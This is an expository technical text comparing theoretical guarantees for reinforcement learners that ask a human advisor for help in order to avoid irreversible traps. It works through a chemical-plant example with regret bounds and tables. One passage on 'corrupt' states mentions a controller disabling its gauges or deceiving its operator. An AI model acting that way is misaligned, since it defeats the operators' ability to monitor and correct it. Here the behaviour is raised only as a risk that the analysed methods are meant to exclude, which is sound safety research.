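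They also have to choose θ and L before the run, and both depend on γ. If they later decide to run the plant for longer, they need different settings to get the guarantee for the longer horizon. Unlike Hedge, which can lower its learning rate over time, Kosoy's algorithm has no version that lowers its threshold.

### Does regret have to grow so fast with the number of hypotheses?

The bound on average regret contains N both as √N and inside a logarithm, so the horizon must grow in proportion to N² ln N to keep the bound the same. With 1,000 simulators instead of ten, the plant would need a horizon of about three trillion rounds to bring the bound down to 0.41. At 100 million rounds, the formula sets θ at 0.0018, which is above each simulator's starting weight of 0.001, so the controller would discard every simulator at the start.

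The worst case over hypotheses is harder still. A bound on the average guarantees only that no single regret exceeds N times that bound. This is how Kosoy obtains a bound of order

$$N^{3/2}\, \big((1-\gamma)\,(t+1)\,B \ln N\big)^{1/4}$$

for every hypothesis on the list. In the example with ten simulators, multiplying 0.41 by ten gives 4.1, so the bound is vacuous. It falls below 1 only for horizons longer than about 29 billion rounds, or 900 years at one round per second. Each doubling of the list requires a horizon more than 64 times as long.

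At least part of this growth comes from the proof. The factor N is unnecessary for the cost of discarding the truth, because the supermartingale argument already limits the probability of that to θN in every environment, not just on average. That argument still applies when the learner discards other hypotheses, since rescaling can only raise the weight of the truth. Only the other three terms then need to be multiplied by N. Balancing them again gives

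$$\theta = \big((1-\gamma)\,t\,B \ln N\big)^{1/4}, \qquad L = \frac{t}{\theta},$$

and a worst-case regret of order θN, so the power of N falls from 3/2 to 1. For ten simulators, θ is 0.042 and the worst-case limit is 1.4 instead of 4.1. That is still vacuous at 100 million rounds, but it falls below 1 at about 370 million instead of 29 billion.

Another possible improvement has little effect. Russo and Van Roy's inequality replaces θ with 1/N in the square-root term. Since θ must be below 1/N, this lowers the learning term, from 0.011 to 0.004 in the example. That term was already the smallest, so the total falls only from 0.413 to 0.406. The power of N stays the same, because the terms for discarding the truth and for asking determine it, and the inequality affects neither.

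The number of requests must grow with N. Suppose the plant passes through N states in turn, and under hypothesis k the high setting cracks the vessel in state k but is the best setting in every other state. The operator uses the high setting one time in ten where it is safe (ε = 0.1) and never where it isn't. A request in one state mainly tests the single hypothesis that predicts a crack there. To get the higher reward without risking a crack, a controller must therefore ask about ten times in nearly every state. The total is of order N/ε, or roughly 100 requests for ten hypotheses and 10,000 for 1,000. Since θ must be below 1/N, Kosoy's limit on requests is larger than this by a factor of at least e ln N.

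The correct power of N in the regret bound remains unknown. Kosoy gives no lower bound that depends on N, and this example does not show that regret must grow as √N or N.

When there are no traps, regret need not depend on the length of the list at all in the long run. The 2018 forum post *dimensional regret without resets* analyses ordinary posterior sampling in a single uninterrupted run, without an advisor. As γ approaches 1, its bound on average regret is of order

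$$\tau\, d_{\mathrm{loc}} \sqrt{(d_{\mathrm{MB}} + 1)\, d_{\mathrm{RVO}}\,(1-\gamma) \ln \frac{1}{1-\gamma}},$$

where τ is a measure of the cost of recoverable mistakes, similar to t, and the other quantities are three "dimensions" of the list:

- $d_{\mathrm{loc}}$ counts how many independent forecasts the hypotheses make for a single state and action. It can't exceed N or the number of states.
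- $d_{\mathrm{MB}}$ describes how quickly the covering number grows as the grid becomes finer, and it is zero for any finite list.
- $d_{\mathrm{RVO}}$ is the longest possible sequence of state–action pairs in which each pair can still reveal a difference between two hypotheses that are close on all the earlier pairs. It is at most N(N − 1)/2, and also at most the number of states times the number of actions.

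For a plant with ten states and four valve settings, $d_{\mathrm{loc}}$ is at most 10 and $d_{\mathrm{RVO}}$ is at most 40, whether the list has 1,000 simulators or a million. The bound also falls much faster than the one for delegative learning as the horizon grows. At 1 − γ = 10⁻⁸, the factor containing γ is 0.0004, compared with 0.01 for delegative learning.

The post's result requires every state to have the same long-run value under every hypothesis, which excludes even a small permanent loss. This no-traps assumption is stronger than the one in earlier posts. The post's stated goal is to extend the result to delegative learning, but it doesn't do so. According to the post, the stronger assumption would become a stronger requirement on the advisor in that extension.

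The 2017 post proves that, for a countably infinite list of hypotheses, regret tends to zero under each hypothesis as γ approaches 1. It gives no rate, so it doesn't show how long the horizon must be for regret to be small.

### What the advisor must never do

The guarantee depends on the advisor never taking an unsafe action. Even a small probability of one per request is too high. Suppose the operator opens the wrong valve and cracks the vessel in one of every 1,000 requests. If the controller made 4,500 requests, the chance of at least one such accident would be about 99%.

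Rare slips can also make the check fail. A hypothesis that correctly describes this operator gives the wrong valve a probability of 0.001. Because any positive probability is enough, the check treats opening that valve as something the advisor might do. If the controller then draws a false hypothesis under which that valve is the best choice, and no other hypothesis rules it out, the controller opens it without asking. Requiring some minimum probability could help, but the learner would then ask about more actions, including safe ones that the advisor seldom chooses, and the theorem doesn't cover that rule.

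*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* assumes an advisor who can already avoid all catastrophes. The paper calls this requirement unrealistic for humans in the real world and adds that the theory therefore can't describe the use of AI to prevent catastrophes.

The post relaxes the requirement in one respect by allowing "corrupt" states, in which the advisor and the reward signal both become unreliable, as might happen if a controller disabled its gauges or deceived the operator. In every other state, the advisor must never take an action that could lead to a corrupt one, and some nearly optimal course of action must avoid corrupt states. The proof replaces the corrupt states with a single trap where the reward is always zero. The earlier theorem then applies, and the learner avoids corrupt states for the same reason it avoids a cracked vessel. The result still doesn't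 cover an advisor who could enter a corrupt state by accident.

The model leaves out only states that can't be reached from the starting state, so a trap one step from the start stays in, although there is no way back from it. One commenter on the post had suspected that the result applied only to environments where every state can be reached from every other, which would exclude traps.

A human who approved every action could protect against traps similarly well, but would have to check 100 million actions in the example instead of taking over at most about 4,500 times. The method's main practical benefits are that the learner asks less often and can eventually earn more reward than its advisor. Both depend on the learner having a good enough model of the advisor to identify unnecessary requests.

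That model is hard to supply, because each simulator needs an exact account of which valve settings the operator would never use in each state. If several operator policies are plausible, each pairing of a policy with a simulator is a separate hypothesis. Ten possible policies would turn 1,000 simulators into 10,000 hypotheses, and a bound that grows as √N would more than triple.

A learner can sometimes avoid traps without an advisor. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies irreparable harm in a simpler problem, where the learner has no mentor but can abstain. For any fixed distribution of inputs, the regret of its cautious algorithm grows more slowly than the number of rounds. This works if abstaining is harmless, but a chemical plant may have no harmless way to do nothing, and its next state depends on what the controller has just done.

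## Can an advisor keep the learner safe without a list of environments?

A controller that only has to imitate the plant's operator doesn't need any simulators. It can list N policies that the operator might be following, such as "open the relief valve when the pressure passes 0.7", and use the operator's answers to find out which one the operator follows. Each answer can be used to score every policy on the list. But these policies don't describe how the plant responds, so the controller can't work out the best policy from them. Its regret is therefore usually measured against the advisor, which here is the operator.

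### Why asking is not enough

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study a learner whose only aim is to avoid catastrophe. In each round it sees an input and either acts or asks the advisor, who demonstrates an action. An action's payoff is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. Regret is the advisor's product minus the learner's. The learner never sees the payoffs, because in practice one can observe only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

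Their negative result is that the worst-case regret tends to 1 if the number of requests grows more slowly than T. In the worst case, the learner is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the advisor would certainly have avoided.

To see why, suppose a gauge reading falls uniformly between 0 and 1, and divide that range into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, either opening or closing a valve is completely safe, and a coin toss decides which. The other action has a chance of catastrophe that rises from zero at the edges of the section to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. The advisor's answer in one section gives no information about the others. If the learner asks the advisor 1,000 times in a million rounds, it has no advice about at least 9,000 sections, and its actions there are wrong half the time on average. Each wrong action has an average risk of 1 in 40,000. The learner takes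 about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly 0.001%.

The number of sections must be between the number of requests and the number of rounds. With a million sections, a wrong action would have an average risk of only 1 in 4 million, and a learner that was wrong in every round would still have about a 78% chance of surviving.

The advisor could have any of 2^10,000 policies here, so even ln N is 6,931. Each answer about a two-way choice supplies at most ln 2 = 0.69 nats of information, so 1,000 answers supply at most 693, far too few to identify the policy. Plaut and colleagues also prove that if the advisor's policy comes from a class that an ordinary online learner could learn, and if similar inputs call for similar actions, then both the regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks the advisor tend to zero as T grows. They left open whether this is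 possible in an MDP, where the learner must also earn reward and its actions affect later states.

### Copying the advisor in familiar states

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give an algorithm for MDPs with traps and no resets. They set two criteria: the regret and the number of requests must both grow more slowly than T. Regret compares two separate runs from the same starting state,

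$$\text{regret} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t^m, \pi^m(s_t^m))\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where $\pi^m$ is the advisor's policy and $s_t^m$ are the states the advisor would reach. If the learner cracks the vessel and the advisor would not have, the regret includes the reward of every later round.

Their main assumption is local generalisation, which means that copying what the advisor did in a similar state is almost as good as asking again. Let P(s, a) be the distribution of the next state after action a in state s. For some constant L and all states s and s′,

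$$\| P(s, \pi^m(s)) - P(s, \pi^m(s')) \|_{TV} \le L\,\|s - s'\|.$$

The left side is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of next states. If L = 1 and the learner copies the advisor's action from pressure 0.50 at pressure 0.51, its chance of reaching a cracked state is at most 0.01 higher than the advisor's was.

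This fails if the right action changes abruptly and the wrong one is dangerous. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a spot on an X-ray whose cancer risk jumps at 3 mm, but argue that a good description of the state would place spots of 3 and 3.1 mm far apart. The learner doesn't need that description or the value of L, but it must measure exactly how far the current state is from earlier ones.

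The algorithm gives each policy on the list an initial weight of 1/N. In every round:

1. It draws an action according to the weights.
2. It looks for a remembered state within a distance ε in which the advisor took that action. If there is none, it asks the advisor, takes the advisor's action and remembers the state.
3. With probability k/T, whatever the outcome of step 2, it asks for the advisor's action and updates the weights. Each policy that would have chosen differently has its weight multiplied by $e^{-1}$, which is exponential weights with η = 1.

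In Kosoy's example with one safe action and one trap, the learner has nothing to remember in the first round, so it asks the advisor, who shows it the safe action.

### Class size and learning rate

Only the random requests in step 3 change the weights. Their timing does not depend on whether the learner's proposed action is right, so errors are as common in those rounds as in the rest. The rounds with random requests therefore form a full-information run of about k rounds. If the advisor's policy is on the list, exponential weights with η = 1 makes at most e/(e − 1) × ln N errors in that run on average. Scaling up to T rounds limits the expected number of errors, M, to

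$$M \le \frac{T}{k} \cdot \frac{e}{e-1} \ln N \approx 1.58\,\frac{T \ln N}{k}.$$

For other learning rates η, the factor e/(e − 1) in Freund and Schapire's bound for a list with a perfect hypothesis becomes $1/(1 - e^{-\eta})$. The table gives the resulting limits on errors for T = 10,000.

| η | 1,000 policies, k = 100 | 1,000 policies, k = 1,000 | A million policies, k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
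| 0.1 | 7,259 | 726 | 1,452 |
| 1 | 1,093 | 109 | 219 |
| 5 | 695 | 70 | 139 |

The limit on errors falls to a tenth with ten times as many requests and only doubles with a thousand times as many policies. If the advisor's policy is on the list, a higher learning rate η always lowers this limit, because that policy never makes an error that could mislead the learner. If the closest policy on the list sometimes disagrees with the advisor, each disagreement can add about 1.6 errors at η = 1 and about 5 at η = 5.

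The 2024 algorithm used a much lower learning rate, the larger of √(p ln N/(2T)) and p²/√2, where p is the chance of a random request. For 1,000 policies and p = 0.1, the rate is about 0.007. Its error bound is 2 ln N/p², or 1,382, compared with 109 for the later method. The bound seems to require dividing each observed loss by p to make up for the rounds without a request, but the main pseudocode omits this step. If one policy were right and the other 999 always wrong, a learner following the pseudocode would propose about 8,000 wrong actions in 10,000 rounds.

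### From errors to regret

An error can do only limited damage, because the learner acts on its own proposal only if the advisor took the same action in a similar state. By local generalisation, each error changes the probabilities of the next state by at most Lε. After M errors, the learner's distribution over states differs from the advisor's by at most MLε. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so this difference loses at most MLε in each round, or MLεT in total. The errors themselves can also lose up to 1 each, which gives

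$$\text{regret} \le M\,(1 + L\varepsilon T).$$

Plaut and colleagues prove this in three steps, each reducing a harder problem to an easier one. They first turn a full-information learner into one that asks only occasionally, then add the check for unfamiliar states. Finally, they show that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in their general model also earns nearly as much as the advisor in an MDP, with no change to the algorithm. Since the learner never uses rewards, its guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. One such function is the chance that the next state falls in a given set, so the guarantee also limits how far the learner's states can drift from the advisor's. Other algorithms with suitable guarantees could replace exponential weights.

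A smaller ε makes errors less harmful but makes more states unfamiliar. On average, at most M requests about unfamiliar states correct a wrong proposal. The others confirm a correct proposal, and any two that confirm the same action must be about states more than ε apart. If the state is a single number between 0 and 1 and there are two actions, the expected number of requests is therefore at most k + M + 2/ε.

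For an n-dimensional state, Plaut and colleagues choose k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε = T^(−1/(n+1)). Regret and requests then both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to logarithmic factors. Their intermediate bounds allow a slightly better choice. Making the regret, the number of unfamiliar states and k all grow at the same rate gives ε = T^(−2/(2n+1)) and lowers the exponent to 2n/(2n+1). The table compares the two choices for n = 1, L = 1, 1,000 policies and 100 million rounds.

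| Choice | k | ε | Limit on errors | Limit on regret per round | Limit on requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 1,093 | 0.11 | 1.02 million |
| Rebalanced | 215,000 | 0.0000046 | 5,070 | 0.024 | 0.65 million |

With a short finite list of policies, the learner can follow the advisor's policy exactly without local generalisation. It asks the advisor whenever the policies that fit all the answers so far give different actions in the current state, and otherwise takes the action they share. Each answer rules out at least one policy, so with 1,000 policies the learner asks at most 999 times. The logarithmic bound becomes useful when the list is much longer than the number of questions an advisor could answer.

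An infinite class is the extreme case. With two actions, its VC dimension d is the largest number of states on which the policies can produce every possible pattern of actions. About (41T)^d policies are enough to approximate such a class, so ln N is at most d ln(41T), or 22d for 100 million rounds. The approximation works only if the states are spread out enough, which Plaut and colleagues express as a limit of 1/σ on how much more likely any set of states can be than under a fixed reference distribution. The regret is then of order

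$$L\,T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\Big(d \ln T + \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big).$$

If an adversary can choose the states freely, the guarantees require a class with finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of errors an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner. This dimension is infinite even for the class of simple thresholds on a line.

The number of state variables matters far more than the number of policies. With one state variable, k falls to 1% of all rounds after 100 million rounds. With the 20 state variables of the earlier simulated plant, reaching 1% would take 10^84 rounds. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that a set of recorded demonstrations could replace many of the requests. They also list its reliance on a perfect distance measure as a limitation, since reliably detecting unfamiliar situations remains an open problem.

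### A pessimistic learner with an advisor

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent plans for the worst case among its most probable environments. It also keeps a list of policies that the advisor might be following. To decide whether to ask the advisor, it draws one environment and one advisor policy according to their weights and calculates that policy's value in that environment. It asks the advisor when this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or when its worst-case value is zero.

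Suppose the worst-case value is 0.5, the sampled pair gives a value of 0.8, and the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2. The agent then asks with probability 0.15. If the advisor's policy is better, the agent keeps asking and observing the results until all its probable environments predict them correctly. The worst-case value of imitating the advisor then rises to its true value.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the limit, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the advisor's and the probability of asking tends to zero, but they give no rate for either. The comparison also starts from the agent's current situation, so if the vessel has already cracked, both policies may be worth nothing and the agent still counts as successful. The separate theorem about events that have never happened before covers the crack itself. It also implies that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably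 never takes an action that the advisor would never take, provided a program within the agent's computing limits can identify such actions.

Letting the advisor act alone at first reduces the need for extreme pessimism. In the earlier example with 2,000 simulators, a failure probability of 0.01 required β = 0.999995. If the advisor's initial actions raised the weights of the true simulator and its twin to 0.4 each, β = 0.996 would be enough from then on.

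### What each method asks of the advisor

| Source | Hypotheses about | Assumptions about the advisor | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Environment and advisor | Takes only safe actions, and an optimal one with probability above ε | The optimal policy |
| Plaut and colleagues | Advisor | Follows a fixed policy from a known, learnable class, with local generalisation | The advisor's reward from the same start |
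| Cohen and Hutter | Environment and advisor | Follows some policy on a countable list | The advisor's future reward from the agent's current position |

A learner that matches its advisor can still earn much less than the optimal policy. Suppose the operator always uses the low valve setting, which earns 0.6 per round, and the high setting is safe and earns 0.9. A perfect copy of the operator has zero regret against the operator, but over 10,000 rounds it earns 3,000 less than it would with the high setting. The learner of Plaut and colleagues ignores rewards, so it can't discover that the high setting is better. Kosoy's theorem doesn't cover this case because the operator never takes the optimal action.

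The pessimistic agent can do better than its advisor. In an example by Cohen and Hutter, the advisor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 1/2. In the long run, the agent takes the better action more than half of the time, however pessimistic it is.

A weaker benchmark also allows a less reliable advisor. If the operator has a 5% chance of cracking the vessel during the run, Kosoy's theorem no longer applies, but the 2024 guarantee still limits the learner's chance of cracking it to 5% plus the learner's regret. Plaut and colleagues argue that anyone deploying AI where mistakes are catastrophic should have an advisor who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better not to deploy the AI.
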